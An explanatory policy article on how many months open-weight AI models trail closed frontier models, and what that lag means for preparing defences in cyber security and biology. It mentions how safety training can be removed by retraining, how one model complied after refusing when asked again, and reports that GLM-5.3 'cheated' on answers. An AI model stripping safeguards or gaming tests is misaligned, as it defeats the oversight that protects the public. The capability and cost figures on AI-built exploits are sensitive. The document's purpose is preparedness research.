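# The lag between frontier AI and widely available AI as time for society to adapt

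## What is the lag between frontier and widely available AI, and why might it buy time?

New AI abilities usually appear first in a few very expensive closed models, which their developers keep to themselves. Models that anyone can download reach the same level months later. This delay is the lag, and some researchers and governments propose using it to prepare against misuse.

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date. A model's abilities depend on its weights, the billions of numbers that its developer adjusts during training and that the model uses to turn a request into an answer. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own machines and lets other people use the model through an app or a programming interface. The developer of an open-weight model puts the weights online for anyone to download, run and modify. People often loosely call such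 models open source, although most developers withhold the training data and code. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, access ranges from models that no outsider can use to models whose weights, data and code anyone can use without conditions.

### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

The company behind a closed model can turn customers away, limit how much they use the model and close the accounts of people who abuse it. Publishing a model's weights gives everyone access at once. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) describe this difference in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Some of them work for Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and the others for Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its own models. They add that the largest open-weight models take a lot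 of computing power and skill to run and adapt, so the risk from these models comes mostly from well-funded groups. The risk may spread beyond those groups, because one skilled team can remove a model's protections and post the altered copy for everyone else.

The developer also loses the ability to monitor how people use the model. With a closed model, it can search requests for patterns of abuse and trace an incident to an account, even if it learns little about what customers later do with the answers. It can do neither once the model runs on other people's machines. Developers can still look for altered copies on public hosting sites, or study how people abuse similar models that run as a service, but Tse and colleagues concede that these methods do not fully replace the lost monitoring.

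Most safeguards are also lost when a model's weights are released. Filters, monitoring and account bans depend on the developer's servers. Refusal training is part of the weights, but anyone who retrains the model on a small number of harmful examples can remove it. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is much harder to undo, though a user can still supply the missing material in a prompt.

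Finally, nobody can take back the release of an open-weight model. A company can fix or withdraw a closed model for all its users on the same day. Sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can delete an open-weight model, which puts off casual users, but copies remain on private machines and a determined person will find one. A closed model can also become open later, even without the developer's consent. In 2023 Meta gave researchers access to its Llama model on request, and somebody leaked it online within a week (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024, *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*).

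The same openness also has benefits, including for defenders. A hospital can run an open-weight model without sending patient data to anyone, and a security team can adapt one to its own network and keep using it whatever the original developer decides.

### From forecast to gaming card

An AI ability becomes widely available in roughly six stages. First, people forecast it. Second, a model inside a company has it. Third, the company lets a few vetted users try that model in a restricted release. Fourth, the ability becomes part of a public service. Fifth, someone publishes the weights of a model that matches it. Sixth, a model with the same ability eventually runs on hardware an ordinary person might own.

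A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the yearly contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, is a good example because it is harmless and the dates are public. In July 2024, two Google DeepMind systems together scored 28 points out of 42, enough for silver. Experts had to translate the problems into a formal language for them, and the computation took two to three days, but it was easy to guess that gold would follow. On 21 July 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) announced that a version of the company's Gemini model had scored 35 points, enough for gold, working in ordinary language and within the contest's limit of four and a half hours. The model must have existed at least a little earlier, but outsiders know only the announcement date. Google DeepMind said it would next give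 a version to trusted testers, including mathematicians.

It is less clear when the public got gold-medal mathematics. On 1 August Google opened Gemini 2.5 Deep Think to subscribers paying $250 a month. But *Deep Think in the Gemini app* (Willison, 2025) notes that this was a faster variant, which reached only bronze on the same problems in Google's own tests, so the product launch does not mark that date.

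According to *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the first open-weight model with gold-level results at the Olympiad and at two major programming contests was DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, dates the release of DeepSeek-V3.2 to 1 December 2025. That model has 671 billion weights, far too many for a home computer. In March 2026, Yang and colleagues, who work at the chip maker Nvidia, scored the same 35 points with an open model that has 30 billion weights. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that a single gaming card costing under $2,500 can run models with up to 40 billion.

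Part of the explanation is that the small model learned from the large one. Yang and colleagues' training data included more than 800,000 proofs and checks of proofs that DeepSeek's model had written. Through this process, called distillation, one open release can speed up the next. The medal somewhat overstates the small model's abilities, though. The model trails a rival of similar size on factual knowledge and on tasks where a model has to act over many steps. Epoch AI also warns that developers often tune small open models to particular tests, so the lag may be longer in real use than on tests.

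Here, then, are several correct answers to the question of how long gold-medal mathematics took to spread:

| Counting from | Counting to | Months (about) |
|---|---|---|
| Silver medal, July 2024 | First gold-level model, July 2025 | 12 |
| Silver medal, July 2024 | Open weights, December 2025 | 16 |
| First gold-level model, July 2025 | Open weights, December 2025 | 4 |
| First gold-level model, July 2025 | Ordinary hardware, March 2026 | 8 |
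| Open weights, December 2025 | Ordinary hardware, March 2026 | 3 to 4 |

Published figures for the lag vary partly for this reason and partly because they measure different abilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists four months for general ability, six to seven for cyber security, and up to a year for consumer hardware. Figures that count from a model's public launch also leave out the time the company had it before release.

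Developers can rearrange the stages too. On 14 August 2026 Z.ai, which co-wrote the framework with Concordia AI, warned that its new model GLM-5.3 was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. It gave selected security partners access first and planned to hold the weights back for two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Tse and colleagues cite this as an example of how to stage an open release, though the release is their own company's. With this approach, a developer can restrict access to a model at first and still release its weights soon after.

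### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (April 2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes two kinds of target a government might set. A frontier target concerns whatever the most advanced models are at the time. One example is reducing the number of players who can build the giant computing clusters behind such models, which export controls on chips might achieve. A fixed-capability target concerns a specific level of ability, however cheap it becomes. Toner's example is the ability to help a novice hack the American power grid.

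The distinction matters because costs move in opposite directions. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, set out why with a simple model. Suppose a developer spends *i* dollars on computing power to train a model. The hardware of the day, *H*, turns that money into a number of calculations, and the training methods of the day, *A*, turn those calculations into performance *p*:

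*p* = *A*(*H*(*i*))

Both *H* and *A* improve over time. As they do, a given level of performance takes less spending to reach, which the three researchers call the access effect, and a given amount of spending yields better performance, which they call the performance effect. If every developer benefits from both, small developers reach last year's level after the biggest spenders have already moved past it. Tasks with a limit on performance are an exception. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, which left almost no room for anyone to lead.

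The access effect can be very large. Training a program to sort a standard set of photographs with 93 per cent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. *The Price of Progress* (2025), a paper by MIT researchers, estimates that the price of running a language model to achieve a given benchmark score falls by a factor of about five to ten every year. When a developer publishes a model's weights, everyone else skips the cost of training and pays only to run the model.

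Meanwhile, the frontier is getting more expensive. Anthropic, one of the leading developers, spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, though some of that pays for serving customers. A government that wants to monitor the frontier can therefore watch a handful of companies with very large computing bills. If it instead wants to monitor everyone who can reach a fixed level of capability, it has more people to watch every year, eventually including some who have only a gaming computer.

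### Preparing before the ability spreads

If defenders see an AI ability before attackers can use it, they can prepare, for example by patching software or changing how a bank confirms payments. Bernardi and colleagues call this adaptation, which means reducing the harm from an ability once it has spread, without restricting the ability itself. Toner calls the time available for it an "adaptation buffer".

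That time, the adaptation window, overlaps with the lag but has different ends. It opens when defenders have enough warning to act, and it closes when attackers have usable access. A defence also has an adaptation time, the time it takes to put that defence in place where people need it. The defence is ready if

date of attackers' access − date of warning ≥ adaptation time

The whole idea then depends on three conditions: enough warning, enough time and defences that work.

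The time society has to adapt can depend more on when the warning comes than on how fast models spread. In the Olympiad case, someone who took the silver medal as the signal had 16 months until open weights, while someone who waited for the gold had four. Toner counts the window from a "clear forecast" of the ability, which may come before any model has it. When OpenAI wrote that its models were on the cusp of helping novices create known biological threats, she considered the window for that ability already open. The window can also open late if a company has a model and tells nobody. It might not open at all if, as Toner suggests could happen, a new technique suddenly makes models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking.

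The time needed to prepare depends on the defence, and the time available can be shorter or longer than the lag between closed and open models. Attackers who get round the safeguards on a closed model can use it before any open model catches up. But an open-weight model that needs a rack of specialised chips is no use to an attacker who can neither buy nor rent them.

Even a long window is of little use if the defences don't work. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers have little concrete evidence on how well most of them perform against AI-related harms. Procedures for responding to cyber attacks are fairly mature, while software for spotting AI-generated content is at an early stage. Pilz and colleagues caution that some fields, perhaps including biotechnology, may favour the attacker so heavily that defenders would struggle even with better models. Defences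 also vary from country to country. Tse and colleagues account for this in their advice on when to publish, under which the same model can be acceptable to release in a well-prepared society but not in a badly prepared one. This advice is hard to apply because published weights reach both societies on the same day.

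## How many months behind are openly available models in general ability?

Epoch AI estimates that openly available models were an average of four months behind the frontier in general ability over the first five months of 2026. This estimate uses a lenient definition of catching up, and a stricter one gives six months. Other estimates made that year range from about two months to about ten, and some of them differ widely for the same model.

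### One scale for many tests

A benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, is informative only for a short time. At first nearly every model fails it, and later the best models all score close to 100 per cent. A test that could tell the models of 2023 apart is useless for those of 2026, and vice versa. So one benchmark can't measure the lag over several years.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks. It uses item response theory, a method from psychological testing that works out both how able each student is and how hard each question is from one set of exam results. The ECI treats AI models as the students and benchmarks as the questions. The models don't all need to have taken the same benchmarks, as long as there is enough overlap to link them. If models A and B share one benchmark, and B and C share another, the ECI can still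 place A and C on one scale.

The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 points and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150, then calculates every other model's score on that scale. Llama 2, Meta's best open-weight model of July 2023, gets 113. The pace of progress gives a better sense of what a point means. Epoch AI found that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) came out.

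### Months and points

On a scale like this, the distance between open and closed models can be measured in points or in months. The gap in points is the best closed model's score minus the best open model's score on the same day, and it shows how much stronger the best closed model is today. The lag in months is the time since the best closed model scored only as high as the best open model does now, and it is the figure needed to estimate when an ability will become downloadable.

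Edwards and Emberson (2026) calculated both figures for Epoch AI in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, they found the open-weight model with the highest ECI score so far, then the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better than it. That day's lag is the number of days between the two dates, and the headline figure is the average of these lags.

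Every score is an estimate, so Edwards and Emberson used a statistical test to decide whether a closed model was "not significantly better" than an open one. They drew new datasets at random from the existing benchmark results, allowing repeats, and recalculated the whole index for each dataset (a method called bootstrapping). If the open model scored higher than an older closed model in at least 5 per cent of these datasets, they counted the open model as having plausibly caught up.

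The average lag was four months. The average gap was 8 points, with a 90 per cent interval of 7 to 11 points, which is roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The 5 per cent rule is lenient, since an open model could lose 94 comparisons out of 100 and still count as level. It also makes the lag look shorter when the scores are less certain, because noisy scores make an occasional win more likely. Edwards and Emberson report that the average lag rises to six months if the open model's best estimate has to be strictly higher than the closed model's. At 14 points a year, the 8-point gap suggests a lag of about seven months, which is closer to this stricter estimate than to the headline figure.

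One model from Epoch AI's table shows how the calculation works. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and its score is 151.6. These are the closed models around it, with the strongest one of April added for comparison:

| Closed model | Release date | ECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 October 2025 | 150.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.5 |
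| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 157.7 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 159.4 |

Gemini 3 Pro was the first closed model in the table to score above 151.6. Under the strict rule, Kimi K2.6 therefore came out 153 days, or five months, after a closed model had passed its level.

The lag grew from five months to 191 days, a little over six months, by the time the study ended on 28 May. It grew by one day every day because no open model in the table beat Kimi K2.6 before then. A strong open release cuts the lag suddenly, and then the lag starts growing again, so any average depends somewhat on where in this cycle the measuring starts and stops.

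The gap in points can change much faster than the lag in months. When Kimi K2.6 was released, it was about 6 points behind GPT-5.4 Pro. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which widened the gap by a quarter, to nearly 8 points, but hardly changed the lag in months.

All these lags give the age of the abilities that open models have now. Someone preparing for misuse wants to know how long open models will take to match a closed model released today, which nobody can measure until it happens. For example, 191 days after Gemini 3 Pro's release, no open model in the table had strictly outscored it, so its own lag would be longer than six months, whatever the average was.

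### CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology, published test results in July 2026 for GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released on 16 June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes the model as probably the most capable open-weight model at the time of its release. Its overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which makes the lag about six months. In cyber security it was similar to Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, a lag of about four months.

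CAISI also used item response theory, in its simplest form. Each model has an ability *θ* and each task a difficulty *δ*, and the chance *p* that the model succeeds at the task is

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*θ* − *δ*))

A model whose ability equals the difficulty of the task succeeds half the time. CAISI rescaled ability so that 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. If one model has even odds on a task, a model 400 points stronger has odds of ten to one, or a 91 per cent success rate. CAISI fitted the overall scale to results from 35 models on 15 benchmarks and fitted a separate scale for cyber security.

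The results depend as much on how CAISI ran the models as on the statistics. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran them on servers it rented, instead of paying an outside company to host the model. It used a compressed version because Z.ai seems to serve the same one to its own customers, and it checked the setup by reproducing Z.ai's published scores on two benchmarks. For the strongest closed models, CAISI turned off the usual filters so that refusals would not lower their scores. The comparison therefore reflects what the models can do, and a member of the public would get somewhat less out of the closed ones.

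### Estimates from 2024 to December 2026

In 2024, before the ECI existed, Epoch AI estimated that open models were about a year behind. In October 2025, it used the ECI to estimate a lag of three months, with a gap of about 7 points. At least part of the fall must come from the new way of measuring, because the October 2025 figure is an average going back to January 2023 and so covers much of the same period as the 2024 estimate.

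DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from December 2024, supports this. In *How far behind is open-source AI?* (June 2026), a programmer writing as yaroslavvb examined 324 open models using a different index, made by the testing company Artificial Analysis. For each of the 23 that had set a new record for open models, yaroslavvb found the earliest closed model with an equal or higher score. DeepSeek-V3 was level with Claude 3 Opus and 9.8 months behind it, the widest gap of the 23. The same method applied to ECI scores gives a gap of about three and a half months, because DeepSeek-V3 scores well above Claude 3 Opus on the ECI, and no closed model passed its level until OpenAI's o1 series in September 2024. The Artificial Analysis index consists of today's hard tests, so, as yaroslavvb points out, older models bunch together near the bottom and their order is unreliable. The ECI is probably the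 better guide, at least for 2024.

The rise from three months to four between Epoch AI's two ECI estimates is too small to be strong evidence that the lag has grown. The two averages cover periods of very different length, and Epoch has also revised the scores. OpenAI's o3 went from 144.2 points in the October table to 147.3 in the May one, a change equivalent to nearly three months of progress at the frontier.

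Later estimates, from other groups and other tests, stay in the same range:

| Source | Date of the comparison | What it compares | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | ECI | 3 |
| Edwards and Emberson | January to May 2026 | ECI | 4 (6 if strict) |
| CAISI | June 2026 | 15 benchmarks | 6 |
| yaroslavvb | June 2026 | Artificial Analysis index | 3.4 |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 |
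| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | Earlier frontier scores | 3 |

The September figure comes from Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which uses data from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. In Mozilla's analysis, this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so a lag of 4.4 months means that the best closed model can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as the best open one can. Mozilla also reports that the ECI gap on 1 September was 5 points, smaller than the average earlier in the year. At the frontier's usual pace, 5 points is also a little over four months.

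The most recent estimate is from 3 December 2026, when the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind (*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, 2026). Even among prominent open models, then, one lag can be nearly twice another, and the shorter one applies only to people who can get and run Kimi K3.1 Pro.

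The lag jumps up and down with each release, so a trend through a few recent points is weak evidence about next year. Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026), a half-joking June post by a company that sells AI services, got its date by extending a straight line through the lag on a single index to zero. It then cautioned that one benchmark does not give the complete picture, and repeated the exercise for 18 of them. In Mozilla's fit, the length of task that open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, faster than for closed models, and the two would meet in about eleven months if both rates continued.

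### Why the estimates disagree

Estimates of the lag depend heavily on the choice of tests, and in particular on whether developers could have seen the questions. DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, has the shortest lag yaroslavvb found for any model, at 2.2 months. But according to the forecasting company FutureSearch, CAISI's tests put the same model eight months behind.

Questions from a public benchmark can end up in a model's training data by accident. A developer can also train on similar questions, or keep adjusting a model until its score on a well-known test goes up. All of this is much harder with a private benchmark. An analysis of 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private, used about 110 comparisons to estimate the size of the effect. For each benchmark, it measured how long after the first closed model the first open model reached each of a series of scores, mostly five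 percentage points apart. In spring 2026, the lag was four to six months on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months on the private ones.

In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by six percentage points on a public coding test and by 36 on an unpublished one. On the public test, SWE-Bench Verified, models fix real faults in well-known software projects. GLM-5.2 scored 75 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 81. On PortBench, CAISI's own unpublished test, models rewrite a program in another programming language. GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. Z.ai had described GLM-5.2's coding ability as between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

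Some of this may have nothing to do with tuning. PortBench is a different and harder kind of task, and a strong model has more room to pull ahead on a hard test. GLM-5.2 and the closed models all scored 95 per cent or more on the three mathematics benchmarks that CAISI used, so those scores are little help in judging which model is better at mathematics. An index that relies heavily on nearly solved tests will make open models look closer to closed ones than they are.

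Private benchmarks have the opposite bias and can make the lag look too long. Their owners don't want to send the questions to the developer of the model being tested, so they often run Chinese open-weight models through an outside hosting company that promises not to keep any data. These hosts sometimes have setup faults that are hard to spot and make the model slightly worse, so the measured lag is longer than it would be for someone who runs the model properly. Some private tests are also not fully private. OpenAI has had access to problems from FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark in the private group, which could have raised closed models' scores early. CAISI avoided the hosting problem by running GLM-5.2 itself and still found a six-month lag, so bad hosting can't explain the whole difference between the short and long estimates.

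It is also unclear how well any benchmark reflects useful work. DeepSeek's R1 was one of the open models that came closest to the frontier on the ECI. It came out in January 2025, about five weeks after OpenAI released the version of o1 that first passed R1's level. But Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, write that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. This is surely an exaggeration, but it fits the suspicion that developers of open models concentrate on what benchmarks measure. By contrast, Cloutier and colleagues think that the open models of summer 2026, such as GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the programming tasks that brought Anthropic most of its growth. If they are right, open models became much more useful between 2025 and 2026 even though the measured lag did not shrink.

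The last difficulty is that a comparison can only include closed models that outsiders have been able to test. Epoch AI leaves out any model without enough public benchmark results and warns that leading companies sometimes hold back their best models for safety or commercial reasons. For instance, its May table has no score for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which beat every other model on five of the nine benchmarks in CAISI's comparison. Including such a model would immediately widen the gap in points.

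An unreleased closed model would change the lag only if it had passed the level of today's open models before any public closed model did. That must happen regularly, since these lags count from a model's public launch. If Google had a working Gemini 3 Pro two months before its November 2025 launch, Kimi K2.6 was seven months behind rather than five.

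## Which lag matters for a particular harm?

A hospital could not use even a perfect estimate of the general lag to work out how long it has to prepare for a particular kind of attack. A general index averages over mathematics, programming, science and many other abilities, while any one harm depends on only a few. An open model can match the frontier in school mathematics but be seven months behind at breaking into a company's network, so the four-month average that Epoch AI calculated would be inaccurate for both abilities.

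Defenders who plan around the average lag also have no margin for error. If about half of abilities spread in two months and the rest in six, the average is about four months, but a defence that takes four months to build will be late for the faster half.

### From a lag to a window

Defenders need to know the adaptation window, which runs from the date they have enough warning to act to the date attackers gain usable access. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023 to test advanced models, uses nearly the same definition in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Each harm has its own dates, so the release of one model can close the window for one harm and leave it open for another.

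The warning date depends on someone knowing which ability the harm requires, having a test for it and telling the people who would have to act. The warning also has to be specific, because a hospital that hears only that AI is getting better at hacking won't know which of its systems to fix first.

The access date depends on the attacker as well as the model, because a harm may require several abilities. As Epoch AI points out, a hacker has to find a weakness in software and then write an exploit, which is code that uses the weakness. If a model can do only one of these, a skilled attacker can do the other, and so gets usable access earlier than a beginner, who has to wait for a model that does both.

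The need for money and hardware can also delay access, though often not by much. GLM-5.2 has about 750 billion weights, but an attacker can rent servers to run it. Lee (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for roughly $1,000 each, an amount a criminal gang can easily afford. Safeguards mostly delay people who use closed models.

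Some of what an attacker needs has nothing to do with AI. Making a virus, for example, takes a laboratory, materials and hands-on skill. If an attacker lacks these, society can still have time to adapt long after a suitable model appears online.

### Two tests, two lags in cyber security

Cyber security has the best evidence on the lag for a particular harm. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, 4 to 7 months behind the frontier. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models from January to September 2025.

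One of AISI's tests has 70 short tasks that each test a specific skill, such as finding flaws in code, attacking a website or breaking weak encryption. AISI grades the tasks by the experience a person would need to do them. Eighteen require only a general technical background, 25 require one to three years in security work, 19 three to ten years, and eight more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

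AISI's other test is a simulated company network of about 20 machines called "The Last Ones". A complete attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which came out just under seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never led the field in cyber security. DeepSeek's lag on this test was therefore at least seven months, and the top of AISI's headline range describes only GLM-5.2.

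The two tests give different results partly because small weaknesses add up over a long attack. Suppose a model has the same chance of success at every step and can't recover from a failure. At 98 per cent per step, it completes all 32 steps about half the time, and at 95 per cent, about one time in five. Real models can retry, so this calculation exaggerates the effect, but it shows how two models can look almost equal on short tasks and very different on long ones.

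GLM-5.2's results fit this explanation. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of the network attack and then stalled. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) describes the same pattern in separate tests. GLM-5.2 showed about as much technical skill as Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on short tasks, but it solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios, often completing the first stage and then failing to build on it. AISI is more cautious about the cause, since a model may stall because it can't plan that far ahead or because it lacks the hacking skill for one step. AISI also treats its network result as the weaker evidence, because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

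Which lag matters depends on the attacker's skill. A professional can plan the attack and give the model one small job at a time, so the four-month lag is the better guide to when an open model becomes useful to them. A beginner who wants to type a single instruction and wait for the result needs a model that can complete every step of the attack, so the seven-month lag is the better guide.

AISI's cost figures show that price would not hold back either of them. At the developers' advertised prices, one full-length run on the network costs about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. On short tasks that both models in each pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task against $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 against 28 cents for DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could buy about 70 full-length DeepSeek runs for the price of one Opus run. The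 extra runs help if the model sometimes succeeds, but they are of little use if it always gets stuck at the same place.

Refusals hardly slowed AISI down either. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused a few of the short tasks but complied when the testers asked again. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so it probably underestimates them slightly. But AISI's test networks have no security staff watching for intruders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so every model would find a well-defended company harder to attack.

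### Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and the choice of threshold

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes tested it together in between. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found it better than GLM-5.2 at cyber tasks and well behind the best closed models:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached in the network attack, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
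| Complete network attacks, out of 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 to 7 |
| Flaws exploited to gain full control, out of 41 | not given | 0 | 20 (average) |

The last row comes from ExploitBench, a public benchmark built on 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. A model earns partial credit for each stage it reaches on the way to running arbitrary code. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent overall, up from 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, but never reached the final stage. That failure matters more than the overall score for judging the risk of criminals taking over computers.

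In the network test, the average is misleading in the other direction. Kimi K3, an open model, usually stopped about halfway, but it completed the attack once, which its average score would not suggest. If its true success rate is one in ten, an attacker who tries ten times has about a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. However, a single success is weak evidence for that rate, and on a real network the failed attempts might alert the defenders.

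The institutes warn that their estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability is unusually uncertain because it rests on ExploitBench alone. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 less than a month after Kimi K3 came out. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, write for Anthropic that GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits by itself, as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview first did about five months earlier. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that it also succeeded at multi-stage attacks in Irregular's tests.

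Epoch AI has a version of its capabilities index for cyber security, which combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of them about building exploits. In October 2026, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used it to compare GLM-5.3 with closed models. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the scores:

| Model | Released in 2026 | Cyber index |
|---|---|---|
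| GPT-5.4 | March | 157 |
| GLM-5.3 (open) | August | 160 |
| GPT-5.5 | April | 162 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | 165 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | by October | 171 |

The lag of six to seven months seems to be measured from October. When GLM-5.3 came out in August, GPT-5.4 was about five months old and GPT-5.5 about four, so the lag was then four to five months, about the same as on AISI's short tasks. The longer figure includes the next two months, when no better open model appeared.

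Defenders have to decide which level of capability would hurt them before they can estimate how long they have. By these scores, an open model could build a complete exploit about five months after Mythos Preview, but no open model on the index was as good at this as Mythos Preview by late October, more than six months after its release. Some of the scores rest on only a few tests, so a difference of five points may not mean much.

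GLM-5.3 took about five months to come near Mythos Preview in cyber ability, so the sudden jump at the frontier gave defenders less extra time than they could have expected. A jump should lengthen the window because it leaves open models further behind. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was around seven months ahead of the earlier trend. If GLM-5.3 had followed that trend at the previous lag, it would have taken about a year to come near Mythos Preview. AISI had warned in July that it could not predict from its results whether open models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

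### Biology: good answers and unskilled hands

Open models have been close behind closed ones on written biology tests for some time. The lag on one such test was close to zero in August 2025, when OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), OpenAI had found that model only 1.2 percentage points worse than its best closed model on the test, which covered practical laboratory know-how and troubleshooting. Two Chinese open models did about as well, and the best open and closed models scored within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

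The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that in 2026 the non-profit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 to be a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks. CAISI also found that it answers sensitive biology questions more often than American models do.

Models can greatly help beginners with biology tasks that don't require lab work. In AISI's research, people with no scientific background had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for a virology experiment if they could use a frontier model as well as the internet. Another study gave 57 novices difficult problems to solve at a computer, some with a time limit of 13 hours (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*). Those with access to AI models were about four times as accurate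 as those with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, although the experts had much less time per question and no AI.

The results were very different when researchers tested people in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had almost no laboratory experience. They worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on five tasks that stand in for the work of producing a virus. About half could use only the internet, and the others could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters turned off.

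Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks and usually got further before failing. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4. The 95 per cent interval was 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have more than doubled the chance of success or may not have helped at all.

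Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons why models' high test scores did not lead to success in the laboratory. Experts write the test questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice when an answer is wrong. Forty per cent of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any one model, perhaps because it is easier to copy a technique from a video than from a description. Tests may also be unrealistic. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, notes that many of them use images selected for scientific papers, while everyday laboratory work produces failed experiments and ambiguous results.

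A real attacker would also face obstacles that the trial removed. Hong and colleagues provided an equipped laboratory and the materials, simplified some of the work, and did not ask anyone to combine the tasks into one complete project.

Researchers disagree about how reassuring this result is. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to complete the core tasks. So few participants succeeded that a trial of this size had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is therefore good evidence against a very large effect in mid-2025, but the trial could easily have missed a smaller one.

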